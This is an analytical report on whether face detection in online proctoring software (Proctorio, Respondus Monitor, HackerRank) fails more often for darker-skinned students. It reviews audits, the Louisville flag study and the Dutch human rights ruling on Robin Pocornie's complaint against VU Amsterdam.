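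This result is less reassuring if the test was small. If a detector failed 4 of 200 white students and 10 of 200 Black students, the rates would be 2% and 5%, and the gap would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. An auditor could truthfully report no significant bias even though the detector failed Black students two and a half times as often. BABL AI had also advised on the detector it was auditing, which makes it less independent than a firm that sees only the finished product.

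Proctorio hasn't made the audit public. It offers the report to current and prospective partners but refused to give it to the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws. When a student at VU Amsterdam complained about the software, the university relied on a confidential study from the vendor, according to a minister's answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Students can't judge such a report themselves, even when their university has seen it and can.

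BABL AI audited a similar product from HackerRank, which runs programming tests for job applicants. HackerRank's system takes webcam pictures during a test and flags candidates if it finds no face in 90% of them. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) follows New York City's rules for bias audits of automated hiring tools, which require a public summary. The audit used pictures from FairFace, and the share that the system did not flag was 1.000, to three decimal places, in every racial group.

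This makes Proctorio's position harder to defend. In its 2022 post *No Social Media Magic*, Proctorio says BABL AI reviewed Satheesan's study and found its foundation "not appropriate". Two years later, BABL AI accepted the same dataset, FairFace, as test data for HackerRank's webcam check, though it warned that the data were limited in amount and quality. HackerRank's result also suggests that a good detector can find the faces in FairFace, including those in odd pictures.

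The HackerRank audit has its own problems. The company ran the test itself, and BABL AI reviewed it. HackerRank wrote that it had used 100 images per category, but the table of results lists 28,000 images in total. Even with only 100 images, finding no failures would make a true failure rate above about 3% unlikely, whereas OpenCV's models missed at least 33% in every group.

### What Johnson and Satheesan said later

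Erik Johnson, a student at Miami University in Ohio, wrote on Twitter that Proctorio used "racist algorithms to detect faces". He also posted excerpts of its code, and Proctorio used copyright notices to have the posts removed. Johnson sued with the help of EFF, and Proctorio countersued. Both sides dropped their claims in a 2022 settlement. Proctorio often cites a joint statement as proof that its critics withdrew the accusation of racism.

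In the statement, which Proctorio published as its *LEGAL UPDATE*, Johnson and Mike Olsen, the company's chief executive, say Johnson relied on "a flawed blog post" and an unrepresentative dataset with no webcam images. They also acknowledge that some face detection algorithms have higher error rates for people of color. Johnson's admission is some evidence, but he made it to end a lawsuit, and the statement contains no new test.

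Proctorio later attributed the "flawed blog post" description to Satheesan as well. She did not sign the statement, and Proctorio cites no other source for the claim that she disowned her work.

### RTL Nieuws's test in 2023

RTL Nieuws tested the detector itself after Proctorio refused to share the audit. It published its results in October 2023, days before the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights was due to rule on a complaint by VU Amsterdam student Robin Pocornie. The broadcaster found that the detector worked significantly less well on Black faces, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023). Three Dutch academics who saw the results agreed. Lucas Noldus of Radboud University said that Black faces were "detected the worst of all ethnicities".

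Proctorio objected that RTL Nieuws had used an unrealistic dataset with no webcam pictures, the same complaint it had made about Satheesan's test. A second test on unsuitable pictures makes it less likely that Satheesan simply made a mistake, but it doesn't show how often the detector fails in exams. The academics could judge whether RTL's results showed a gap between groups, but not whether exam webcams would produce the same gap.

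In its *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Proctorio added that face detection depends on lighting "for all users, no matter their skin color". That is true, but the same dim room can cause more failures for one group than another, as Respondus found in its own videos. Proctorio also wrote that it was not acceptable to tell people who had difficulty getting into an exam that there was no significant bias. This reply is more useful than its earlier ones, because a student who can't start an exam needs help whatever the average failure rate is.

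The Racism and Technology Center's *Current state of research* (2023) goes further than RTL Nieuws. The Dutch organisation, which had helped Pocornie with her complaint, wrote that every test of every system has found that darker faces are harder to detect. That claim is too sweeping, because Respondus found no such pattern in normally lit videos in 2022, and HackerRank found none in its 2024 test. Both companies were testing their own products, so their results need independent confirmation, but they are reason enough to doubt that the problem is unavoidable.

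### A test that would settle it

The test would need Proctorio's current extension, unmodified, and students using their own webcams. The testers would record each student's self-reported race and measure skin tone in person under standard light, so that a dim room could not affect the measurement. Each student would go through the webcam check and a practice exam of normal length, first in their usual room, then in good light, in dim light and with a bright window behind them.

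For each group, the testers would report the share of students who failed the check three times, and how many minutes per hour the software lost a face that a human viewer could see. They would need nearly 600 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between failure rates of 2% and 5%. Adding videos of the same students would help less than adding students, because one person's failures tend to have the same cause. A company that says it has 5 million active users a week should be able to find enough volunteers.

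The testers could settle the argument about the models by running OpenCV's default models on every frame of the same videos and comparing the results with the extension's. If the two detectors often disagreed, Proctorio would be right that its current models are different. To find out what students faced in the spring of 2021, the testers would have to repeat the comparison with a copy of the extension from that time, and Proctorio would have to confirm which files were decoys. Proctorio has already let the other side in a lawsuit over biometric data examine its code.

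## The Louisville study of Respondus Monitor

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* used records of students taking real exams, unlike the tests of Proctorio's detector, which used collections of photos. Deborah Yoder-Himes and other biologists and psychologists at the University of Louisville in Kentucky published the study in September 2022. They gathered the reports that Respondus Monitor had given instructors in autumn 2020 for one exam in each of four large science and technology courses, along with each student's self-reported race and sex.

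The 357 students fell into three skin-tone groups: 41 darker, 187 medium and 129 lighter. (In the study's reversed numbering, the darker group is categories 1 and 2.)

### How flags differed by skin tone

The table gives the average per student in each group.

| | Darker | Medium | Lighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from Frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
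| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Darker-skinned students made up 11% of the sample but received about a third of all flags. "Missing from Frame" flags accounted for 81% of the difference between the darker and lighter groups, which suggests that face detection was the main source of the gap.

At the detection rates in the last row, the software would find no face for about 13 minutes of a one-hour exam with the average darker-skinned student and 5 minutes with the average lighter-skinned student. Some of that time is due to students looking down or covering their faces with their hands, not to detector errors. The software would flag about 4.6 of the 13 minutes and 0.9 of the 5. The ratio between the groups is larger for flagged time (4.9) than for undetected time (2.8), probably because the software does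 not flag short gaps and darker-skinned students had more long ones.

"Low Face Detection" flags were rare, but darker-skinned students were 5.6 times as likely to get one as lighter-skinned students.

Most students had a low review priority. The study lists 358 priority scores, one more than its number of students: 293 low, 19 medium and 46 high. Darker-skinned students were significantly more likely than the other two groups to have a medium or high priority. ("Significantly" here means that chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 5% of the time.)

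The averages are a poor guide to a typical student, because flag counts were very uneven and at least one student had 57. The researchers therefore used tests that rank all the students and compare the groups' ranks, so that a few extreme counts have little influence. This makes the differences between groups more reliable than the averages alone would suggest. However, flags, flagged time and review priority all depend partly on the same detector, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

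### The results by race and sex

Five racial groups were large enough to compare, and the only significant differences were between Black and white students. The software flagged Black students for an average of 2.80 minutes and white students for 0.85 minutes. It also detected Black students' faces for less of the exam and gave them more "Missing from Frame" flags.

Black students had an average priority score of 1.60, compared with 1.23 for white students, apparently on a scale of 1 (low), 2 (medium) and 3 (high). If the ratio of medium to high scores in each group was the same as in the whole sample, about 35% of Black students and 13% of white students scored medium or high.

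Men and women had similar results on every measure except the share of time with a face detected, which was significantly lower for men. But the subgroup averages imply an overall rate of about 88% for both sexes, so this difference has little practical importance.

Yoder-Himes and colleagues then combined sex with skin tone, as Buolamwini and Gebru had done. Darker-skinned women received 5.6 times as many flags as lighter-skinned women, and the researchers concluded that women with the darkest skin faced much more bias than men with similar skin. This is the study's weakest main conclusion, because the sample included only 24 darker-skinned women and 17 darker-skinned men, and the comparisons that reached significance were mostly with lighter-skinned students. With so few darker-skinned men, a real difference between them and lighter-skinned men could easily fail to reach significance.

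The detection rates also show little sign of an extra disadvantage for women. The software detected the faces of darker-skinned women 78% of the time and lighter-skinned women 92% of the time, a gap of 14 percentage points. For men, the rates were 81% and 94%, a gap of 13 points. Darker-skinned women also had significantly more internet interruptions than every other group, which may have led the software to flag them more often.

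*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a review of AI in testing, repeats the conclusion without these reservations, saying the 2022 research found "race, skin tone, and gender bias" in the face detection algorithm. The evidence for gender bias is much weaker than for race or skin tone bias.

### What the researchers saw in the videos

Students who cheat more, or leave their seats more, would deserve more flags. To check for this, the researchers watched the videos of 298 students. The software no longer held recordings of the other students, who had graduated or left the university.

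Twelve students showed signs of possible cheating, such as using another screen, repeatedly looking off camera or talking to someone about the exam. None of the twelve was Black, nine were white, and ten were in the medium skin-tone group. When reviewers were unsure, they recorded no cheating.

The absence of Black students from the twelve could be due to chance. If Black students had made up a tenth of those reviewed and cheated as often as everyone else, a group of twelve would still include none of them about 28% of the time. The result doesn't show that Black students cheated less, but it also doesn't support the idea that cheating explains their extra flags.

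The software gave eight of the twelve students who showed possible cheating a low priority, two a medium priority and two a high priority. If the 298 students had the same mix of priorities as the whole sample, about 54 of them had a medium or high priority. Four of those 54, or 7%, showed possible cheating, compared with 3% of the students with a low priority. An instructor who watched only the medium- and high-priority recordings would have missed two-thirds of the possible cheating and spent most of the time on students who had apparently done nothing wrong. These rates are very rough because there were only twelve cases.

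Many students leaned on their hands, moved too close to the screen or went out of view, and the researchers found no significant differences between groups in how many did so. But they recorded only whether a student did this at any point, not how often or for how long. A student who looked down once counted the same as one who looked down forty times, though the second would get many more flags.

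The researchers also didn't sort the flags into missed detections and real absences. The group averages imply about 560 "Missing from Frame" flags in total, and someone could have watched each flagged moment and noted whether the student's face was visible. This would have given a false-flag rate for each group, which is much better evidence about the detector than the total number of flags.

### Could lighting explain the gap?

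Darker- and medium-skinned students were more often lit from behind or the side, while lighter-skinned students were more often lit from the front. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03, meaning a 3% probability of a difference this large by chance alone). The researchers thought lighting could contribute to the gap in flags, but that the pattern was not significant enough to explain such strong differences.

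That reasoning is mistaken because a p-value depends on the number of students as well as the size of the difference. A large difference in a small group can produce a p-value of 0.03. The p-value also doesn't measure how much a bright window impairs detection.

Their other arguments are better. They found no significant difference in lighting between racial groups (p = 0.61), yet the software detected Black students' faces significantly less often than white students'. They also found no link between the position of the light and flags among students as a whole (p = 0.23). However, they recorded the light's position and not its brightness, so a student with a weak lamp in front of them would count as front-lit even though the software might still have trouble detecting their face.

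Lighting and biased software can both be part of the explanation, because the same poor lighting can leave less contrast on dark skin than on light skin.

| | Lighter-skinned students | Darker-skinned students |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the light behind them | 20% | 40% |
| Missed by the software with light in front | 5% | 5% |
| Missed by the software with light behind | 10% | 30% |
| Missed overall | 6% | 15% |

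The overall gap is 9 percentage points. If darker-skinned students had the same lighting as lighter-skinned students, the software would miss 10% of them, and the gap would shrink to 4 points. If the lighting stayed the same but the software detected backlit dark faces as reliably as backlit light ones, it would miss 7%, and the gap would shrink to 1 point. A vendor could correctly say that better lighting would remove more than half the gap, even though better software would remove nearly all of it.

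Research on detecting whole people, as self-driving cars must, also suggests that both factors matter. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested one detection program on photos artificially darkened to different levels. The program did worse on every skin tone as the photos got darker. With equal numbers of photos for each tone, it still generally detected lighter-skinned people more often, although its confidence scores for the people it detected did not differ significantly between tones.

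The University of Denver's *Inclusive Use of Proctoring Technology* describes the problem for people with darker skin as "mostly associated with lighting". The Louisville researchers agreed that extra light could help, but objected to requiring it of darker-skinned students. Being told to add a lamp would remind these students just before an exam that the software treats them differently, and the stress could hurt their performance. The researchers did not measure this effect in their own students.

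### How strong is the case against the software?

The researchers concluded that the software's algorithms showed "a clear bias". Their data clearly show that it flagged darker-skinned and Black students more, but are less conclusive about why.

The raters agreed on exact skin tone 47% of the time, but most of their disagreements involved categories 3 and 4, and the researchers reduced this problem by later merging the two. Random mistakes in the remaining labels would usually make the groups look more alike. Dim photos could have exaggerated the gap by skin tone, but not the gap by self-reported race.

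A more serious weakness is that the researchers examined possible causes one at a time. The four courses may have had different exam rules, for example. If one exam allowed notes and had more darker-skinned students, those students would have looked down more and received more flags. Respondus recommends its "Relaxed" setting for exams with notes or written work for this reason. The researchers adjusted flagged time for the length of each student's exam, but didn't compare students within the same course.

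A joint statistical model could separate several causes at once. One suitable model would be:

log(expected flags) = a + b × darker skin + c × poor light + d × (darker skin × poor light) + course effect + log(exam time)

"Darker skin" and "poor light" are 1 if they apply to a student and 0 if they don't. The number b measures the skin-tone gap in good light, c measures the effect of poor light on lighter-skinned students, and d measures how much more poor light affects darker-skinned students. The model could also include the camera and the internet connection. But with only 41 students in the darker group, and fewer of them in poor light, its estimate of d would be very uncertain.

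Internet trouble probably explains little of the gap. Darker-skinned students had slightly more interruptions, but interruptions did not differ significantly by race. The evidence is incomplete, though, because students with very slow connections often had no video and so were left out of the study.

A weakness in the detector is the most likely main explanation for the gap, with lighting as a contributing factor. The gap is large, comes mostly from one kind of flag, and appears whether students are grouped by skin tone or by race. But the sample comes from a single university and one version of the software, so the 5.1 ratio between the darker and lighter groups' flags is not a reliable estimate for other universities.

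### Respondus's test on one-minute videos

On 11 October 2022, three weeks after the Louisville study appeared, Virginia Commonwealth University's *Learning Systems Announcements* (2022) reported to staff that Respondus had published its own audit. In 2022, Klum and Smetters found 92 missed-face errors in 45,186 videos from Casual Conversations, and in 2025 they found 18 in the same videos.

The dataset has some advantages over the Louisville sample. Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues recorded paid actors in five US cities (*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, 2021). About 1,000 of the actors, or a third, had one of the two darkest skin types, compared with 41 students in Louisville. Eight raters voted on each person's skin type using frames from several videos, so poor lighting in one video was less likely to affect the label.

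Because Klum and Smetters excluded real absences, they could also count errors, which the Louisville researchers could not do from the flags alone.

But actors chatting to a camera behave differently from students working on an exam. Klum and Smetters acknowledge that the videos lack some common exam behaviour, such as students resting their heads on their hands. Some videos also show two people. If the detector found only one of them, the audit might not have counted an error, because it looked for periods when the detector found no face.

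Respondus says in *Why We Do Our Own Machine Learning* that fairness testing works best with data from online exams, "not general-purpose data sets". By that standard, Casual Conversations is a second-best test. Klum and Smetters report that Respondus has also tested real exam recordings since 2015 and found no significant differences between groups after controlling for covered faces, badly framed faces and poor recording conditions. For privacy reasons, Respondus doesn't share the recordings, so outsiders can't check this result.

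In the 2022 audit, the higher error rate for the darkest skin disappears in good lighting but remains in the dark videos. Klum and Smetters write that this finding, the audit's most important, "disappears when lighting is controlled for". That is misleading, because comparing people within the dark videos also controls for lighting, at least roughly.

The significance tests also warrant some caution. A single error in 135 videos produced a statistically significant difference for people aged 78 to 87, which Klum and Smetters sensibly dismissed. A test that treats each person's 15 or so videos as independent would also overstate the evidence for a difference in error rates between skin tones.

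The 18 errors that remained in 2025 were too few to show even a large gap in error rates between skin tones. If people with the darkest skin appeared in a sixth of the videos and the detector treated everyone equally, they would have six or more of the errors by chance about 7% of the time. An error rate twice the overall average would therefore miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

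Klum and Smetters acknowledge this limit, but Respondus' *The latest innovations in online proctoring* tells customers that the updated paper shows that results "are equitable across skin tones". The update supports the claim that errors have become rare but can't show that they are equally rare for everyone.

### How small error rates add up over an exam

The audit's error rates are per video, and the videos are short. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021), which used the same videos, puts their total length at about 846 hours. That is an average of 67 seconds per video, so 60 videos together last about as long as a 67-minute exam.

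If each 67-second stretch of an exam had the same independent chance p of an error, the chance of at least one error in n stretches would be 1 − (1 − p)^n, the formula NIST gives for database searches. With the 2022 rate of 0.2% and n = 60, this is 11%, or about 23 students in a class of 200. With the 2025 rate of 0.04%, it is 2.4%, or about 5 students. The next table gives the chance for longer exams.

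| Length of exam | At the 2022 rate | At the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 67 minutes | 11% | 2.4% |
| 2 hours | 19% | 4.2% |
| 3 hours | 27% | 6.2% |

Joining short videos together could also leave some errors uncounted, because a long failure that starts near the end of a video gets cut off before the software would count it.

Real errors cluster, however, as those in the bar exam's repeated identity checks probably did. If 5% of students sat in badly lit rooms and all the errors happened there, an overall rate of 0.2% would mean a rate of 4% per stretch in those rooms. Over 60 stretches, students there would average 2.4 errors each, and 91% of them would have at least one. Only about 4.6% of all students would be affected, instead of 11%, but most of them would have the problem repeatedly.

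A low average can therefore hide a serious problem for a small group. If poor lighting also affects dark skin more, as the 2022 audit found, darker-skinned students would have more than their share of these repeated errors.

### Why the two studies need not conflict

Even over a whole exam, the audit's error rate would produce far fewer errors than there were flags in Louisville. At 0.2% per stretch, a student would average 0.12 missed-face errors in 67 minutes, or 0.32 in three hours. In Louisville, lighter-skinned students averaged 0.83 "Missing from Frame" flags, and darker-skinned students averaged 4.79.

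Much of this difference probably comes from what the two teams counted. The Louisville figures include every time a student actually looked away or left, while Klum and Smetters removed real absences. The Louisville students also used ordinary webcams, slouched, leaned on their hands, and took their exams with the 2020 version of the software. Respondus may have improved its detector before the 2022 audit, and the company's later results show that large improvements were possible.

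Neither study found that women as a whole did clearly worse than men, and both found the most trouble among people with the darkest skin. They differ mainly over good lighting, where the audit found no disadvantage for dark skin. The Louisville researchers did not publish detection rates by skin tone for well-lit students, so their results cannot contradict the audit on this point.

### Newer software and the search for a replication

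Respondus says its detector can now find faces in very dark rooms and its software now prompts students to fix lighting that is too dark or too bright. The prompts should help students who can easily turn on a lamp. But Respondus's current list of flags includes warnings about bad lighting and a separate flag for multiple warnings. A dark-skinned student in a dim room might therefore avoid a "missing" flag and get a lighting flag instead. The 2025 audit counted only missed faces, so it would not show that change.

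No published study from 2023 to 2026 appears to have repeated the Louisville comparison on a newer version of Respondus Monitor. RTL Nieuws and HackerRank tested other products, using photos instead of exam recordings. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) says academics agree that proctoring software is more likely to flag students with darker skin. It cites earlier work for this and adds no new measurement of flags by skin tone, so such citations can make the evidence look broader than it is.

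*Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025), the closest later work, examined whether the backgrounds of human proctors and test takers affected decisions about rule violations. Age and gender did not appear to matter, but proctors were less likely to report violations by people of similar nationality to their own. Decisions based on AI signals seemed less prone to this bias than decisions based only on human judgment, though the researchers called for more evidence. They did not study skin tone or failures to detect faces, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the Louisville result.

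## Robin Pocornie's complaint against VU Amsterdam

The Louisville researchers could compare groups using exam records for 357 students, but a student who suspects that the software works badly on her own face has little more than her own experience to go on. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, had this suspicion and complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), the public body that judges discrimination complaints. In December 2022 the Institute told VU to prove that Proctorio's software had not discriminated against her. In October 2023 it ruled that VU had proved this but had discriminated in how it handled her complaint.

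### The messages, the lamp and the first complaint

VU held most of its exams online in the 2020–21 academic year. Before students could see the questions, Proctorio checked through the webcam that someone was there. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023) describes this as facial recognition that checks whether the right student is taking the test. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' press release, *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), instead describes face detection, so Pocornie's case is about missed detections rather than mistaken identity.

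Pocornie said the software often failed to find her and showed messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark". Several times it also shut her out of the questions during an exam, and she had to log in again. The check worked when she shone a lamp directly on her face, according to Dutch News' *Cheating algorithm did not discriminate against black student* (2023). She said the interruptions made her lose time and caused her stress and anxiety.

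VU's student ombudsman would not take up Pocornie's complaint or refer her to the right office. She had to approach several bodies before the university looked into it, as NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) reports. VU then denied that the software had discriminated. It had asked Proctorio, which said that an outside investigation had found nothing wrong, and VU thought an unstable internet connection was a better explanation than skin colour, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022).

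Pocornie filed her complaint with the Institute on 15 July 2022, NL Times reported that day in *Webcam exam software “discriminatory,” doesn’t recognize darker skin tones, says student* (2022). The Racism and Technology Center advised her. Within three days, a member of parliament put questions about the case to the education minister. The minister answered in *Vragen van het lid Van der Laan (D66)* (Van der Laan and Dijkgraaf, 2022) that institutions must take care that their software does not discriminate, and that he wanted VU and Pocornie to find a solution together. They did not find one, and the Institute continued with the case.

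### How the burden of proof moves to the university

Dutch law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. An algorithm discriminates directly if it uses a protected characteristic, such as sex or nationality, as a criterion. Nobody claimed that Proctorio's software did this. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule or practice particularly disadvantages a protected group, such as people of one race, and the organisation cannot adequately justify it. A webcam check that applies to every student but fails more often on dark skin could fit this definition.

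The organisation can defend itself by showing that the practice has a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and proportionate. Preventing cheating is clearly a legitimate aim, so a university would probably have to argue mostly that it needed the software and that the harm was proportionate. Under European law, an organisation can be liable even if its AI system discriminated by accident, as Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues (2024) explain.

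Under article 10(1) of the Dutch Equal Treatment Act, the person who complains must first present facts that suggest discrimination, known as a prima facie case. If she does, the other side must prove that there was no discrimination. *Kroniek oordelen College voor de Rechten van de Mens* discusses this article in a review of the Institute's decisions.

Even that first step is difficult when the suspected cause is an algorithm. A student sees the messages on her own screen but not the code or anyone else's results. Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues point out in *From data subjects to data suspects* (2023) that she may not realise she has been treated differently, and that she will struggle to find a group to compare herself with if she doesn't know how the system works.

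The Court of Justice of the European Union has dealt with this problem in other cases. Someone who has no effective way to examine the practice may support the presumption with more general data. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) summarises the Court's reasoning: the burden moves if the person would otherwise have no effective means of enforcing the ban on discrimination. (The paper suggests monitoring a system's output as a way to collect the first evidence, which is something a university could do much more easily than a student.)

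The Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) applied this reasoning to exam software. In its *Evaluatie gelijkebehandelingswetgeving 2017-2022* (2023), it explains that it had to interpret the presumption broadly because people monitored by algorithms cannot see how the system reaches its decisions.

### The interim decision of December 2022

The Institute reached its interim decision on 7 December 2022 and published it two days later. Pocornie and VU agreed that the software had sometimes inconvenienced her, and academic research had found that face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin. The Institute relied on both facts. Neither would have been enough alone, because her trouble could have had many causes and the research was about face detection in general, not Proctorio's detector.

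The Institute did not accept either of VU's two answers to the complaint. In the first, VU cited an investigation that Proctorio had commissioned and kept secret, so neither Pocornie nor the Institute could check it.

VU's second answer was its own log data on students' logins and restarts. According to VU, the data showed that Pocornie had not taken exceptionally long to log in or had an exceptional number of restarts. But VU had not sufficiently compared her with other students. For example, it had not supplied their average login times. The Institute gave VU ten weeks to produce better evidence.

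Jacobine Geel, the Institute's chair, called the decision an important moment whatever the final outcome, and the press release described it as the first time anyone had made algorithmic discrimination plausible. But the Institute's evaluation mentions a partial precedent from 2020, when the opaque pricing of the dating app Tinder raised a suspicion of discrimination. Pocornie's case was new because research on a whole type of software helped one person shift the burden of proof.

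The decision did not find that VU had discriminated. Dutch News later wrote that the Institute had first "found in favour of Pocornie", but the Institute had done so only on the burden of proof.

### What the login records showed

VU responded with a statistical report by one of its own professors, according to the *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) from Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. The group analysed the report at the request of the Racism and Technology Center and argued that it did not prove the software was free of discrimination.

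On 17 October 2023, the Institute nevertheless ruled for VU on this point. It found that Pocornie had not had more problems during her exams than other students, and that her skin colour had not caused the problems she did have. In one exam, she had taken longer to get through the check and had needed to restart. According to Times Higher Education, the Institute attributed this to causes unrelated to her skin colour, such as her glasses and a weak internet connection.

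Proctorio gives more detail in its response to RTL Nieuws, and says the figures come from VU's investigation. Pocornie took 15 exams and got into 14 of them within a minute. The other took two minutes, and she was in a support chat with a Proctorio employee at the time. Both she and the company concluded that her glasses were the problem, and she passed the check after adjusting or removing them. There were no chat transcripts for the other exams, so Proctorio concludes that she passed each time on her first or second attempt.

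This is fairly good evidence that the software never kept Pocornie out of an exam for long. It also supports the glasses explanation for the one delay, since changing the glasses solved the problem. But it fits her account of repeated error messages too. Proctorio's chat opens only after several failed attempts, so she could have seen "face not found" once at the start of each of the other 14 exams without leaving a transcript.

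The two accepted explanations also cover different problems. A poor connection can interrupt an exam and force a student to log in again, but it is much less likely to cause a "face not found" or "room too dark" message, because Proctorio's face detection runs on the student's own computer.

Glasses could cause a failed detection, especially if light reflects off them. The lamp could have caused such a reflection if it was on during that login. But skin colour could still be a second cause. If a face has little contrast in the webcam picture, a reflection may be enough to make the detector miss it, while a lighter face with the same glasses might still pass. To separate the two causes, VU would have had to show that students with glasses had about the same failure rate whatever their skin colour.

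A more basic problem with the log comparison is that the logs record how long a student took to log in but not what she did to make the check work. If Pocornie set up a lamp before an exam and then got in within a minute, her login would look like anyone else's. Her complaint was partly that she needed the lamp at all. After the ruling, Times Higher Education quoted her as saying that she had sat her exams "with a light in my face" and that her white classmates had not needed one.

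### Why one student's records cannot clear the software

Comparing Pocornie with other students shows whether she had unusually many problems, but not whether the software fails more often on dark skin, because a single student's results vary a lot by chance. Suppose the check fails on the first attempt 10% of the time for lighter-skinned students and 20% for darker-skinned students, and that exams are independent. The table shows how many students would have a given number of failures over 15 exams.

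| Failed first attempts in 15 exams | Lighter-skinned students | Darker-skinned students |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 55% | 17% |
| 2 | 27% | 23% |
| 3 or more | 18% | 60% |

A darker-skinned student with three failures would not stand out, since nearly one in five of her lighter-skinned classmates would have at least as many. VU could truthfully say that her record was normal, even though the software failed for darker-skinned students twice as often. The difference would be clear from the totals for 50 students in each group, which would be about 75 failures for lighter-skinned students and 150 for darker-skinned students.

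VU probably could not have made that group comparison from its logs alone, because it would have needed to know each student's skin colour or race. The Institute's later guidance for organisations, *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2026), describes the lack of such data as a common difficulty. Processing the data usually requires a legal basis, but according to the guidance, Statistics Netherlands can sometimes do the analysis without identifying anyone. VU could also have asked volunteers to try the webcam check.

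The main criticism of the ruling is that the Institute examined Pocornie's case in isolation. She had used general research to establish the presumption of discrimination, but VU could rebut it with evidence about her alone. Naomi Appelman, who chairs the Racism and Technology Center, said the outcome "shows how difficult it is to legally prove that an algorithm discriminates". She acknowledged that the organisation could not conclusively prove discrimination in this case.

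The Institute's approach is defensible because Pocornie had complained about what happened to her, and records of her own exams are more direct evidence of that than studies of other companies' software. If individual evidence could never outweigh general research, a university might lose even if its software had worked perfectly for the student. But indirect discrimination is about how a practice affects a group, so evidence that one member had an ordinary number of problems only partly answers the question. The ruling is therefore much more convincing on whether Pocornie had unusual trouble logging in than on whether the check put darker-skinned students at a disadvantage.

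### No fault in trusting the vendor

The Institute also considered VU's failure to have the software tested for discrimination before using it, but did not blame the university, according to *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, an article in VU's independent newspaper, Ad Valvas. The Institute understood that VU, under pressure from the pandemic, had relied on what Proctorio told it.

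Giannopoulou and colleagues, writing before the final ruling, took a stricter view. They argued that universities have a duty to make sure a practice does not unduly disadvantage any students before introducing it, and should choose a vendor that can guarantee this. The Institute's leniency depended on the emergency, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile. A university that buys proctoring software now has time to ask for error rates by skin tone, and years of published research show why it should.

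The Institute treated the vendor's assurances differently in its interim decision and its final ruling because it was answering different questions. In 2022 it would not accept an unpublished audit as proof of what the software did. In 2023 it accepted that VU had acted understandably in believing the vendor. A university could therefore be blameless in buying the software and still be unable to use the vendor's assurances as evidence later.

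### The seven-month delay

The Institute ruled against VU on its handling of the complaint. VU had waited seven months before dealing with it, although it then did so "relatively swiftly", in words quoted by Ad Valvas. The Institute also criticised the ombudsman for not sending Pocornie to the right place.

News reports differ on this part of the ruling. Dutch News reported that VU had not handled the complaint carefully enough, while Ad Valvas reported that the university discriminated and that the delay was "attributable to racial discrimination". Over the years, the Institute has developed a duty to treat discrimination complaints with care, and in its evaluation it proposes writing that duty into the law. The finding probably means that VU broke this duty, not that its staff put off the complaint because Pocornie is Black.

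The duty matters in a case like this because records and memories of an exam become less useful with time, and a student may have to take more exams with the same software while she waits. If VU had investigated in the first week, it could have asked Pocornie to repeat the webcam check with and without the lamp, and with and without her glasses. The results would have been better evidence of the cause than the login records VU relied on two years later.

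VU Amsterdam apologised on the day of the ruling. In its statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university said it deeply regretted that the student "felt unheard in her experience", and promised to review how it handled complaints. It also said it would reconsider whether and how it could hold remote exams responsibly, taking into account students who cannot come to campus. The statement mentions that no discrimination occurred through the software but describes the other finding only as a lack of "sufficient care".

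Pocornie called the second finding painful. She was disappointed by the ruling on the software but said she was proud that the case had made educational institutions think harder about whether their technology works equally well for everyone.

### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling is not binding. The Institute can't impose a fine or award damages, so Pocornie could not have received compensation from it even if she had won. Still, more than three quarters of its findings of discrimination lead the organisation concerned to take measures, according to the interior minister's letter to parliament, *Reactie op evaluaties College voor de Rechten van de Mens* (Rijkaart, 2025).

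The Institute also did not find Proctorio's detector unbiased, writing that its judgment "does not rule out" discrimination by Proctorio or similar software in other situations. A student with a different camera, a darker room or a longer record of failed checks could bring a new complaint, and the Institute could decide it differently despite the 2023 ruling.

The Institute can also investigate on its own initiative whether an organisation discriminates systematically. Such an inquiry could have tested the software on many students, which the individual complaint did not do. In its evaluation, published the same month as the ruling, the Institute said it lacked the staff to conduct these inquiries regularly. Its preliminary investigation of the Dutch tax authority's treatment of childcare benefit claimants had taken a year and a half.

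### How lawyers and the Institute have used the case

Legal scholars have mostly focused on the interim decision. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) uses it to illustrate how personal experience and scientific research can together provide prima facie evidence of indirect discrimination. Giannopoulou and colleagues cite it as evidence that equality law can address failures that data protection law does not easily cover. Both works show how a student can shift the burden of proof, but they appeared before the final ruling and so do not show how a university can meet that burden.

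*Algorithmic Unfairness* also asks how far European discrimination law covers software that works badly for some people without shutting them out. The Institute addressed a similar question in September 2023, a month before it ruled on Pocornie's complaint, in a case about the Dutch dating app Breeze. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) explains that the Institute interpreted "access" broadly, reasoning that an app gives non-white users less access if it works sufficiently worse for them. By the same reasoning, a student who always gets into her exams but needs a lamp and several attempts to do so could have a discrimination claim.

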